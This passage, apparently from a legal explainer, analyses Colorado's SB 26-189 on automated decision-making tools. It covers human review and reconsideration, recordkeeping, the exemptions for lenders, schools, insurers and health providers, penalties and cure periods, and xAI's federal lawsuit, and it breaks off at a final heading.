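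Under the August draft, someone who corrects their data can also have the decision reconsidered. The deployer must then repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data and report the result. In the points formula, the missing year of experience is worth 2 points. If the tool ignores gaps as short as two months, the applicant also recovers the 4 points lost for the gap. The new score would then be 67, still below the 20th-ranked person's 72. The employer could report that it had reconsidered the decision and reached the same result, even though nobody had yet read the résumé.

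The draft didn't require a human to take part in this kind of reconsideration. The applicant could argue that the Act does, because "human" in "human review and reconsideration" can be read as describing both "review" and "reconsideration". It is simpler to ask for both human review and reconsideration, as this applicant did.

The manager who conducts the human review opens the two-column résumé and finds a bookkeeping certificate in the second column that the tool missed. The certificate would have raised the score by 5 points, to 72. The manager doesn't have to follow the formula and can decide that three years of relevant experience and a certificate are enough for an interview.

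The employer's answer had to contain the reviewer's decision, the type of review, the factors the reviewer considered and the reasons. The reasons had to relate to the evidence and couldn't be "a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". An answer along these lines would meet that standard:

> A manager read your résumé and the correction you sent us and overrode our decision not to consider your application. Our software recorded the wrong end date for your office job and missed your bookkeeping certificate. With three years of experience and the certificate, you meet the requirements for an interview.

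If the manager had instead upheld the rejection, "the job requires experience with payroll, and your résumé doesn't show any" would have been a sufficient reason, if both parts were true. It wouldn't have been enough to say "our software ranks candidates by how well they match the job."

### Records of the review

The August draft required the employer to record who conducted the review, the reviewer's authority and training, and when the review took place. The record also had to show what primary evidence was available to the reviewer, what the reviewer could find out about the tool, and whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification. The law firm Seyfarth warned in the full title of its August update, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), that the rules "create more operational work than the statutes suggest",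 and this list is a good example.

Most of it would take a few minutes on a well-designed form. The more serious problem is that the draft required a record of the evidence "available" to the reviewer, which may not be what the reviewer looked at. An employer could truthfully record that the résumé was available even if the manager never opened it. In the comment that Contestability published, Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. The Department should adopt this suggestion. The reviewer already has to tell the consumer which factors mattered, so recording which documents they read would add little work.

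### Pausing the outcome

The August draft required a deployer to pause an adverse outcome "where possible" until the review was complete. The Act doesn't mention a pause, so the Department would have to defend this requirement as a way to implement the right to reconsideration. That argument is reasonable when a review would otherwise come too late to help.

Pausing a decision during a review is most useful when a company is about to take something away. Suppose a tenant whose lease ends on April 30 requests a review on April 5. The landlord has until May 20 to answer, so without a pause the tenant might have to move out 20 days before learning that the landlord had reversed its decision. An employer can similarly postpone a dismissal, and a bank can keep an account open.

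A refusal is harder to pause. If a bank suspends its denial of a loan, it must either lend the money or leave the applicant where they were. An employer could keep a vacancy open, but a 45-day delay would harm the people it wants to hire and the colleagues covering the work. The draft didn't explain what "where possible" meant, and it can't sensibly mean wherever a delay is physically possible. Thornhill's proposal to protect people from "avoidable harm" during a review is a better test because it focuses on what the person would lose by waiting.

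### When somebody else has the job

Suppose the Denver employer hired someone else on March 22, two weeks before the applicant asked for a review. The Act requires the employer to reconsider its decision but doesn't require it to hire the applicant or dismiss the new employee.

The employer might argue that it has nothing left to review because someone else already has the job. The August draft described a meaningful review as one that "could change the Adverse Outcome", and no review can now give this applicant the job. But if this argument worked, an employer could avoid nearly every review by hiring quickly. Since the employer has 30 days to explain a rejection, the right to review would usually expire before applicants learned about it.

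The applicant's best answer is that the adverse outcome happened earlier, when the employer chose which 20 résumés to read. The employer can still reverse that choice by interviewing the applicant for the next similar vacancy, or by adding the applicant to the list it consults before advertising one. This could help the applicant nearly as much as a timely review if the company hires office coordinators several times a year, but if it hires one every ten years, the applicant may gain only a corrected record and an honest explanation.

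The reversibility factor can support either side. An employer can argue that a review is less useful when the employer can't reverse the outcome. The applicant can point to the presumption, which treats irreversible harm as a reason to require a review. The applicant's reading fits the draft better, but the employer's point still affects how useful the review would be.

### Do reviewers correct software or follow it?

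A right to human review is valuable only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. Most research on this is about people who see a recommendation while making an initial decision, and the results depend heavily on what else those people know and how they work.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favored one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. They had full authority to disagree, but the researchers had controlled the quality of the résumés, so reading them gave participants little reason to reject a recommendation.

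Professional experience doesn't solve the problem. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to evaluate 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Reviewers may therefore pay the least attention to tools that are usually right, whose occasional mistakes are also the hardest to notice.

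People did better in a real workplace, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Staff at a child-abuse hotline used a scoring tool to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault had miscalculated some of the scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the details of each call, so they could compare the score with other information about the family.

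When people see a recommendation also affects how much they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of presenting AI advice with 199 participants. Designs that made people think for themselves, such as by having them decide before seeing the recommendation, reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

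These studies suggest that primary evidence and the rule against defaulting to the output are the most important parts of Colorado's definition. Authority is necessary, but the participants in the résumé experiment had it and mostly followed the AI anyway. An account of the principal factors can help a reviewer find a specific error, such as the missing certificate, but by itself it is a weaker protection. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also supports hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a view, which employers can already do before the original decision.

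None of the four studies tested an appeal. A reviewer who receives a complaint about a particular date has a reason to check it, so reviewers may catch more errors than the studies' participants did. But reviewers work for the company whose decision they are judging, and reversing it means admitting a mistake to someone who may be thinking of suing.

### Cost, consistency and the reasonableness limit

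Businesses regard human review as one of the most demanding parts of the law. Crenshaw asked for staged compliance dates on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and gave human review as the example of a "highest-impact" obligation. NetChoice asked the Department not to set the same deadlines for every sector and type of decision.

NetChoice is right that the same period doesn't suit every decision. Forty-five days is much longer than it takes to read a résumé, and too long for a tenant whose lease ends in a month. It may be too short for a dispute that requires records from several institutions. But having no deadline would be worse for consumers, because a company could wait until the review no longer mattered. The Department could keep the 45 days and allow an extension when the deployer explains why it needs one and the person won't lose anything essential in the meantime.

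NetChoice also warned that too much human involvement "risks reintroducing the inconsistency that well-designed automated tools reduce". This concern has some merit. If the Denver manager interviews the applicant ranked 140th because that applicant complained, the people ranked 21st to 139th may still be waiting for someone to open their résumés, and some of them may be better qualified. Without the review, though, the employer would be consistent only in that it ignored all of them, and the tool consistently misread résumés with two columns. The fairest response to a successful review is to look for other people affected by the same error, which neither the Act nor the August draft required.

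For consumers, the reasonableness limit is the most obvious weakness in section 1705. A limit based on the deployer's own costs and capacity is open to EPIC's criticism that deployers can avoid responsibility. A company that saves money by replacing all its recruiters with software has nobody qualified to review the software's decisions, and under the August factors it could cite that as a reason to refuse human review.

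The attorney general can't remove the limit, because the legislature wrote it into the Act. There is a sensible case for having one. If a large employer rejects 50,000 applicants in a year and each requests a half-hour review, the reviews will take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 12 people. The case is weaker at a more realistic volume. If 2% of applicants ask, the employer needs 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. The Department could prevent the worst abuse by providing that a deployer can't rely on a shortage of reviewers that it created. The deployer already bears the burden of proof, and a company that can afford to process 50,000 applications will have difficulty proving that it can't afford one part-time reviewer.

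## How the duties change in lending, education, insurance and health care

Federal law already requires a bank that denies a loan to send the applicant a letter, and colleges already have procedures for students who dispute their records. SB 26-189 lets lenders and schools adapt these letters and procedures instead of creating separate ones for Colorado. It exempts insurers and health-care organizations from most of its duties.

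The Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version of the bill described certain entities as exempt "to the extent the entities comply with other legal obligations". That is roughly true of lenders, but insurers are exempt because another law applies to them, whether or not they comply with it.

| Sector | Other law | What the Act excuses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act | A separate letter after an adverse outcome, if the federal letter has the right content | Notice before use, correction, human review, records |
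| Education | FERPA, on student records | Separate channels and procedures | Content of notices and disclosures, correction, reconsideration, records |
| Insurance | Section 10-3-1104.9, on insurers' algorithms | All duties in the practice of insurance | Duties to employees and job applicants |
| Health care | HIPAA, on health privacy | Sections 1701 to 1706 | Duties to employees and job applicants, a general notice to patients, disclosures about financial assistance, section 1707 |
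| Medical devices | Oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Sections 1701 to 1706 | Section 1707 |

The details below on federal letters come from Rule 6.7 of the August draft, which probably became Rule 7.7 in October. The adopted wording may differ.

### Adding Colorado's disclosure to a federal letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires creditors to tell applicants their decision, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A creditor that denies credit must also give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

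The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers decisions based on consumer reports, such as credit reports and background checks. A company that turns someone down because of a report must send a notice that names the agency that supplied it and explains the person's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. If a lender approves a loan but charges more because of a credit report, it may have to send a "risk-based pricing notice" instead. Neither notice has to mention any software used in the decision.

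Under section 1704(6), a creditor's federal notice replaces the Colorado disclosure only if it "also satisfies" the Act's own requirements. On a strict reading, this only saves the creditor from sending a second notice. But the same subsection says the notice may include "a brief statement" that a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and exercising rights under the Act. Nothing prohibited creditors from including such a statement, so the legislature probably meant that a brief statement is enough to describe the tool's role.

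The Colorado Department of Law's August draft was looser in two ways.

| | The Act | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use a federal letter | Creditors | Any deployer that owes one under ECOA or FCRA |
| The tool's role in the decision | Required, though a brief statement is probably enough | Not required |
| How to get details about the tool and use the rights | Required | Required |
| Deadline | 30 days after the decision | 30 days after the decision |

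The Act requires a description of the tool's role. The Department may have left it out because the federal letter already deals with the denial, but the Act authorizes only "guidance" on how Colorado's disclosures interact with other laws. A rule that excuses part of a statutory duty is easy to challenge, so a lender should describe the tool's role even if the adopted rule doesn't require it.

Suppose a bank receives a complete application for a $15,000 personal loan on March 22, 2027. Its software estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the bank denies the loan on April 5 because the estimate is below its minimum. The bank's usual letter gives two reasons, high credit card balances and less than a year in the current job, and names the credit bureau it used. For Colorado, the bank could add:

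> We used software to estimate how likely you were to repay this loan, and we denied your application because the estimate was below our minimum. You can use this link to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can also use the link to request your data, correct errors, or ask for a person to reconsider our decision where that is commercially reasonable.

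ECOA gives the bank until April 21 to send its letter and the Act gives it until May 5, so one letter sent by April 21 satisfies both. If the bank instead offers $8,000, ECOA lets it wait for the applicant's answer and send the denial up to 90 days after the offer, which would be July 4. If the smaller loan is an adverse outcome, as the reduced scholarship was in the August draft, the Act's disclosure is still due on May 5.

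SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, asked the Department to drop the August requirement to send disclosures by two methods, so that lenders could keep the delivery methods they use for ECOA and FCRA. Lenders may not have needed this change for their ECOA and FCRA letters, because Rule 6.7 set conditions only on the letters' content and timing. The request matters more for decisions that don't involve a letter required by federal law.

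### What lenders still have to do

A lender must give notice before it uses an automated decision-making tool, so a denial letter comes too late to meet that requirement. The lender still needs a link or a sign where people apply.

The rights to correction and human review also remain, because section 1705 has no exception for lenders. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) told bankers they would have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account. The adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS.

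Banks could argue that they are exempt from the right to correction. SB 26-189 ties that right to the Colorado Privacy Act, which exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. For corrections, SB 26-189 overrides several of the privacy act's exceptions but not this one, so a bank could claim that the legislature meant to keep it.

The argument has some force, but it fits badly with the rest of the Act. Section 1704(6) provides for creditors' letters to explain how borrowers can use their rights under Part 17. Section 1708(6), which addresses the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act directly, only protects companies from having to disclose information in violation of that law. The bank would have to provide human review in any case, because that right doesn't depend on the privacy act.

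In its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), AFSA, a trade group for lenders, argues that the Act is "not sufficiently tailored to avoid duplicating" existing requirements. This is hard to accept where a lender only has to add three sentences to a letter. It is more plausible for corrections, since a borrower who finds a false late payment may now dispute it with both the credit bureau and the bank. Even then, the disputes serve different purposes, because the bureau can fix the record that other lenders will see, but only the bank can reconsider its own denial.

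Most of the new work for lenders involves existing accounts. ECOA generally doesn't require a notice when a creditor acts on an account because the customer is behind on payments, so the bank in the August draft's debt-collection example had to write a full Colorado disclosure. Because the adopted definition also covers loan servicing, lenders will need to send letters about decisions ECOA never required them to explain.

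SIFMA asked the Department to let mortgage lenders meet the documentation duties by relying in good faith on the rules of federal housing agencies and of the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. The Act has no such provision. However, the documentation duties apply to developers, so a lender that only uses another company's underwriting software usually has no documentation to write.

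### Employers and landlords that use consumer reports

Section 1704(6) covers only creditors, but the August draft let employers and landlords use their FCRA notices in the same way. In the draft's example of the employer that picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, the tool draws on a consumer report. The employer can therefore add the information about the tool and the applicants' rights to the FCRA notices it sends the other 77.

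An FCRA notice to a job applicant doesn't have to give the employer's reasons, and Rule 6.7 didn't require the notice to include them or the tool's role. The 77 applicants could therefore learn less about their rejections than people whom a tool ranked on their résumés alone. An employer could also reduce what it has to explain by buying more data about applicants. But the statute gives employers no basis for leaving out the tool's role, so an employer would be safer including it.

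The Denver employer can't use an FCRA notice because its tool relies only on the résumé and the application form. If the vendor added work histories from a consumer reporting agency, the employer would need the applicants' written permission to get the reports. Before emailing the 180 rejections on March 1, it would also have to send each applicant it planned to reject because of a report a copy of that report and a summary of their rights.

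The August draft also accepted notices under any other federal, state or local law, such as a letter ending a household's energy subsidy, if they met all of Colorado's disclosure requirements. (It cites section 1703, on records, where it must mean 1704.)

### Schools and colleges

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. It lets parents, and students once they turn 18 or start college, see education records and ask the school to amend inaccurate ones. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing.

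A school subject to FERPA can send its Colorado notices and disclosures through the channels it already uses for FERPA, such as a student portal, but the required content is the same. In the August draft's scholarship example, the college still has to explain what the software did and give the principal reasons, though it doesn't have to follow the rule on two delivery methods. In another example, a private high school outside FERPA rejects an applicant partly because its software inferred future grades from social media. That school also has to follow the delivery rule.

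Section 1705(2) similarly lets a school handle corrections and reviews through its existing procedures, if the school offers a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. This condition matters because FERPA doesn't require a school to reconsider a decision that relied on a student's record. A FERPA hearing decides only whether the record is accurate or misleading.

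A procedure for reconsidering decisions doesn't duplicate a FERPA process that can only amend records, though a college might argue that the Act doesn't require a "separate or duplicative" process from a school that already has one for FERPA.

Rejected applicants are the hardest case because FERPA gives rights only to students who have attended the school, so an applicant rejected by a college's software can't use the college's FERPA procedures. The college could argue that applicants have no right to request a correction, since the Act mentions only a "parent, guardian, or eligible student" when it describes how to request one. But that reading would exclude the people most affected by enrollment decisions, which the Act lists first under education. The better reading is that a college must open its FERPA procedures to applicants or set up a process for them.

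These provisions cover only decisions relating to education, so a school that ranks applicants for a teaching job has the same duties as the Denver employer.

### Insurers

Section 10-3-1104.9 of Colorado's insurance law, enacted in 2021, prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly on grounds such as race, sex and disability, including through algorithms that use outside consumer data such as credit histories. It directs the insurance commissioner to write rules requiring insurers to explain how they use such data, manage the risk of discrimination and assess their models for it.

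Under section 1708(1), an insurer that is "subject to" section 10-3-1104.9 of the insurance law is "in compliance with" Part 17 in the practice of insurance, which covers underwriting, pricing and claims. The insurer doesn't have to show that it has tested its models or sent anyone a notice. An insurer that violated section 10-3-1104.9 would still be exempt from the Act, although the commissioner could take action against it under the insurance law.

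Few insurers that deal with consumers fall outside section 10-3-1104.9. The main example is title insurers, which protect home buyers against defects in ownership. These insurers must provide the disclosure after an adverse outcome "to the extent applicable". The Act does not expressly excuse them from the rest of Part 17, but they could argue that the disclosure is their only duty, since the legislature would have had no reason to mention it if all of Part 17 applied.

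It is less clear whether home insurers are exempt. The commissioner has written the rules on algorithms for particular types of insurance, beginning with life insurance, so they may not yet cover the policies an insurer sells. Such an insurer can still claim the exemption because the basic ban on unfair discrimination applies to it. But in one of the August draft's examples, an outside claims administrator uses software to deny a home insurance claim, and the insurer has to send a disclosure. The Department simply assumed that the Act applied to this insurer.

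The exemption covers insurers and their affiliates, but not the independent companies that sell them software. A vendor of underwriting software must still give its customers documentation under section 1702, including information for disclosures that most of those customers will never send.

Section 1708(2) keeps hiring covered. If an insurer uses the Denver vendor's tool to choose claims adjusters, rejected applicants get the same notices and reviews as anyone else. This makes sense because the insurance law regulates how insurers treat customers, so job applicants would otherwise be protected by neither that law nor SB 26-189.

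### Hospitals, clinics and health plans

Section 1708(3) exempts "covered entities" under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, from sections 1701 to 1706. These are mainly health plans and providers that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. The section also exempts their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them, for the services they provide to covered entities. If a hospital's software decides which patients can see a specialist, neither the hospital nor a vendor acting as its business associate owes patients an explanation or a review under SB 26-189.

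The exemption doesn't cover employment, so a hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs has all of a deployer's ordinary duties. It covers health-care providers only if they operate "from a location within Colorado". A Utah clinic that treats Coloradans by video isn't exempt, though an out-of-state health plan can be. A therapist who takes only cash and never bills insurers electronically is usually not a covered entity, and so usually isn't exempt either.

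A covered entity must also give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", including covered ADMT. It can put one sentence in the privacy notice that patients already receive, and the sentence doesn't have to identify any tool or decision.

Medical devices have their own exemption. For example, sections 1701 to 1706 don't apply to software that detects strokes on brain scans if the FDA oversees it as a device, even when a cash-only clinic uses it. Scheduling or billing software doesn't become a device just because a hospital runs it.

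Section 1707's provisions on liability for discrimination still apply, because neither exemption lists that section. Both exemptions do list section 1701, which defines the terms that 1707 uses, so a hospital could argue that 1707 means nothing without those definitions. A court would probably use the definitions anyway, because otherwise it would be ignoring the legislature's choice of which sections to list.

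The health-care exemption also lists section 1706, on enforcement by the attorney general, which complicates enforcement of the notices that hospitals must still give. The attorney general would probably rely instead on section 6-1-105, where the Act separately makes a violation of Part 17 a deceptive trade practice.

### A denied hospital discount

Hospitals must disclose more when they use a covered ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance. Colorado's discounted-care law limits what hospitals can charge patients whose household income is no more than 250% of the federal poverty level. Suppose a patient lives in a household of three with an income at 230% of that level, but the hospital's software misses a newborn and counts only two people. Because the poverty level is lower for a smaller household, the software calculates the income at about 290% and the hospital denies the discount.

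The Act requires the hospital to describe the decision and the software's role, list the types of information used, and explain how to correct data and ask for human review. The hospital can do this in advance with a general statement, perhaps on the application form, or send a notice within 30 days of the denial. Either way, it doesn't have to tell the patient that the software counted two people in the household. Even the notice sent after the denial can list "household size" without giving the number used.

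| | Borrower denied a loan | Patient denied a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A notice that the bank uses software in lending decisions | A general notice about advanced technologies |
| After the decision | A letter with the software's role and the reasons, or how to request them | A notice within 30 days, unless the hospital gave the information in advance |
| On request | The software's name, version and developer, and the personal data used | The patient's own records under HIPAA |
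| Errors | Correction by the bank, and a separate dispute with the credit bureau | Correction under HIPAA and the discounted-care law |
| Human review | Where commercially reasonable | "Where applicable" |

The patient's right to human review is doubtful. The hospital must explain how to request it "where applicable", but the Act creates that right in section 1705, which doesn't apply to hospitals. A hospital could conclude that patients have no right to review unless another law gives them one. The patient could reply that section 1708(3)(e) excuses hospitals from a duplicate appeal process only if they provide these "review opportunities", which suggests that the legislature expected patients to have them. The patient would do better to appeal under the discounted-care law.

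### How much of insurance and health care the Act still reaches

The Act changes nothing for most policyholders. Someone whose car insurance premium rises because of a credit report still gets an FCRA notice, but a driver whose insurer's own model predicts more accidents may get no explanation under either the FCRA or the Act. Section 10-3-1104.9 goes further than SB 26-189 in one respect, because it directly addresses discrimination by insurers' models. But testing for discrimination looks for patterns across many customers, so a model can pass even if one driver is overcharged because of an incorrect mileage figure.

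The insurance commissioner could fill much of this gap. Section 3 of the bill allows but does not require the commissioner to adopt rules on insurers' notices and disclosures to consumers. That power took effect when Polis signed the bill.

HIPAA is a weaker substitute because it is mainly a privacy law. It lets patients see their records and ask for amendments, but it doesn't make a hospital explain or reconsider a decision about care. Other laws often let patients appeal when a health plan refuses to pay, but not when software puts them at the bottom of a hospital's waiting list.

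The Act still matters to employees of hospitals and insurers and to people who apply for jobs there. For patients, it has more effect at providers on the margins of health care than at mainstream ones. A cash-only therapist who uses software to choose new clients must give an explanation to each person turned away, while a large hospital that uses the same software must give its patients only one general notice.

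## Records, enforcement and penalties

Companies must be able to prove that they gave the notices, explanations and reviews SB 26-189 requires. Both developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, but the period starts on a different date for each group.

### When each three-year period starts

A developer must keep each record for three years after creating it. Its records must include version identifiers, changelogs, and the documentation and notices of material updates it gave to deployers. A deployer must keep whatever records are "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after the date of the consequential decision. SB 26-189 lists records for deployers that are similar to those developers must keep, but only as examples.

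The different starting dates can leave a deployer without evidence it needs. If the Denver vendor writes its documentation on January 5, 2027, the Act lets it delete that record on January 5, 2030, eight weeks before the employer's minimum period ends. If another customer uses the same version to reject someone in December 2029, that customer must keep records until December 2032. The vendor has to keep documentation available while it has customers for the tool, but it could delete old records soon after retiring the product, so deployers should save their own copies.

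### What the Denver employer has to keep

For the rejections of March 1, 2027, the Act's minimum period runs until March 1, 2030. The Act doesn't list particular documents for hiring, but the employer would have trouble proving compliance without these:

| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| A dated copy of the application page | The notice was there before the recruiter used the ranking |
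| The vendor's documentation, the tool's version number and any update notices | Which version ranked the applicants, and what the employer knew about it |
| The ranked list and a log of the résumés the recruiter opened | Whose rejections the tool influenced |
| The 180 disclosures, with the dates on which the employer sent them | The employer explained its decisions by March 31 |
| Requests for data, correction or human review, with the answers | The employer responded properly and on time |

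The duty covers the person who gets the job as well as those who don't, because hiring someone is also a consequential decision. If the employer hires on March 22, it must keep its records of that decision until March 22, 2030. If a manager reverses a rejection in May after a human review, a cautious employer will treat the reversal as a new decision and keep the file for three years from the date of the reversal.

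Employers usually have to keep many of these records for longer. Colorado's Protecting Opportunities and Workers' Rights Act of 2023 requires them to keep job applications and other hiring records for five years, and SB 26-189 defers to any longer period in another law. The Denver employer should therefore keep its hiring file until at least March 1, 2032.

Banks and landlords have a different reason to keep records of their decisions about customers and tenants for more than three years. The attorney general generally has three years from a violation to sue under the Consumer Protection Act, and longer if the consumer couldn't reasonably have discovered the violation sooner. Because a disclosure is due up to 30 days after the decision, a lawsuit over a missing disclosure could begin after the deployer was allowed to delete its records.

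A company that believes its tool had no material influence needs good records too, because a reviewer's notes may be its best evidence that the Act didn't apply.

### Who can enforce the Act

Under the Consumer Protection Act, district attorneys and injured consumers can usually sue over deceptive trade practices, as the attorney general can. SB 26-189 makes a violation of Part 17 a deceptive trade practice but lets only the attorney general enforce it. The Denver applicant can complain to the attorney general about a missing disclosure but can't sue over it. (The Act leaves private lawsuits for discrimination under other laws intact.)

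A violation of SB 26-189 is itself a deceptive practice, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that the company deceived anyone or meant to break the law. The Consumer Protection Act lets the attorney general subpoena documents, ask a court to order a company to comply and seek civil penalties.

### How penalties add up

The maximum penalty is $20,000 for each violation, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). Section 6-1-112 of the Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved. If the Denver employer sends no disclosures to the 180 people whose résumés nobody opened, its maximum penalty is:

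180 × $20,000 = $3.6 million

The maximum would be higher if any of the 180 people were 60 or older, because section 6-1-112 allows up to $50,000 for a violation against someone that age. If 10 of them were, the maximum would be $3.9 million, with $500,000 for those 10 and $3.4 million for the other 170.

The maximum penalty is less clear if the employer violates several duties at once. Suppose it also failed to post a notice before using the tool, and this failure affected all 200 applicants. Leaving aside the higher maximum for older people, the attorney general could add $4 million for the missing notices to the $3.6 million for the missing disclosures. The employer could answer that the Consumer Protection Act lists violating Part 17 as a single deceptive practice, so each person counts only once. The maximum would then be $4 million, because the 180 applicants who didn't get the disclosure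 are among the 200. The text doesn't settle this, although the attorney general can point out that the notice and the disclosure are separate duties in separate subsections.

These figures are maximums. A court would be unlikely to impose $3.6 million on a small employer that forgot to send one batch of emails. But the large potential penalty still gives companies a strong reason to settle, especially those that reject thousands of people a year.

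### Sixty days to fix a violation

If the attorney general thinks the company can cure the problem, the attorney general must send it a notice of violation before suing. The company then has 60 days after receiving the notice to cure the problem. If the Denver employer receives a notice on June 1, 2027, it has until July 31 to send the missing disclosures.

Those letters would still be at least two months late. The Act doesn't define a cure, and a strict attorney general could decide that a missed deadline can't be cured. That reading would exclude most violations of the disclosure duty from the cure period, which the legislature presumably didn't intend. Late letters also tell applicants what the tool did and how to ask for a review, though by July the job will probably no longer be open.

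A violation is much harder to cure if the employer has deleted the scores and the ranked list, because it can't explain the rejections or reconstruct its records. The attorney general could then sue without first giving the employer 60 days to cure the violation.

The attorney general can also skip the cure period after showing that a company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that knows about the disclosure duty but waits for a notice before complying takes a considerable risk, because its decision to wait is evidence of a knowing violation.

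"Repeatedly" is harder to interpret. If it means more than one affected person, the 180 missing letters were repeated violations and the employer gets no chance to cure them. Crenshaw asked the Department to limit both exceptions to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance". That is a sensible reading of "repeatedly", because otherwise almost any employer that made a mistake with a group of applicants would lose its cure period. The limit doesn't suit "knowingly", because a company can deliberately withhold an explanation from one person, and the Act requires only one of the two conditions.

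A company that fully cures a violation in time seems to be safe from a lawsuit over it, because the Act authorizes a lawsuit if the company "fails to cure". Under the Senate's version, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff described it on May 6, a company that cured a violation avoided penalties, but the attorney general could still ask for an injunction against future violations. The enacted text doesn't contain that provision.

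If the attorney general discovers another violation during a lawsuit and the company corrects it within 60 days of written notice, the court may, but does not have to, treat the correction as a reason to reduce the penalty.

### The expiration in 2030

Section 1706(3), which contains the cure period, its exceptions and the annual enforcement report, expires on January 1, 2030. After that, the attorney general can sue over an unintentional first violation without giving notice.

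Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators on enforcement, with separate figures for developers and deployers. The report must include the number of actions the office filed and completed, the number of cure periods it offered, the number of companies that failed to cure in time, and the number of violations it considered incurable.

Legislators will get only two of these reports, in January 2028 and January 2029, because the requirement expires just before the third would be due. They will get no report on 2029 unless the attorney general volunteers one or they extend the requirement. This may be another drafting oversight. It makes sense to end the right to cure once companies have had three years to learn the law, but there is no good reason to stop counting enforcement actions then. Legislators would learn more from the reports after 2030, when they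 could compare enforcement with and without a right to cure.

### Who will do the enforcing

The legislature budgeted $46,190 for writing the rules in the 2026–27 fiscal year. Related costs of $10,096 from elsewhere in the state budget bring the total to $56,286. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff projected no cost for the following year, assuming that companies would obey the law and that the Department of Law would handle complaints about ADMT as part of its existing work on deceptive trade practices.

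The Act has no dedicated enforcement staff. The Department can bring a case, and one large settlement might persuade other companies to comply, but it will have to divide its lawyers between investigations of hiring tools and cases about ordinary scams and false advertising.

The next attorney general will decide most of the cases. Phil Weiser, who oversaw the rules, won the November election for governor and will replace Jared Polis, as Paul (2026) reported in *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, will succeed Weiser as attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She takes office on January 12, 2027. Even a company that rejects someone on January 1 has until January 31 to send its disclosure, so Griswold will handle nearly all violations of that duty.

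Companies can therefore infer little about what Griswold will do from Weiser's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The plan also adds little protection for honest mistakes that a company can fix, because the Act already allows 60 days to fix them until 2030. It matters more for mistakes that a company can't fix or has made before, where the Act lets the attorney general sue immediately. The twelve-month delay that the Chamber wanted would have protected companies against a change of policy.

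### xAI's lawsuit

A federal court order may restrict early enforcement more than Weiser's plan does. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Weiser, in his official capacity as attorney general, in the US District Court for the District of Colorado, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*. The lawsuit challenged the 2024 Act, which the legislature hadn't yet replaced.

The company made six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket. Its main free-speech argument was that the 2024 Act pressured developers to make their models express Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the 2024 Act prohibited algorithmic discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity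 or redress past discrimination.

The United States asked to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed the same day. Federal civil rights law entitles the government to join an equal-protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The government argued that the 2024 Act itself caused discrimination, because companies would have to consider race and other traits to remove disparities from their systems' outputs. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the intervention appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's executive order on the subject.

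Colorado didn't oppose a pause, because legislators were already negotiating a replacement. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint motion that the United States had filed. The order has two main parts:

- The attorney general may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction.
- xAI must ask for that injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after the "final adoption" of the rules.

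Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) attributes the pause to the likelihood that a new bill would supersede the 2024 Act. The judge didn't decide whether the Act was constitutional.

### Does the order block the new Act?

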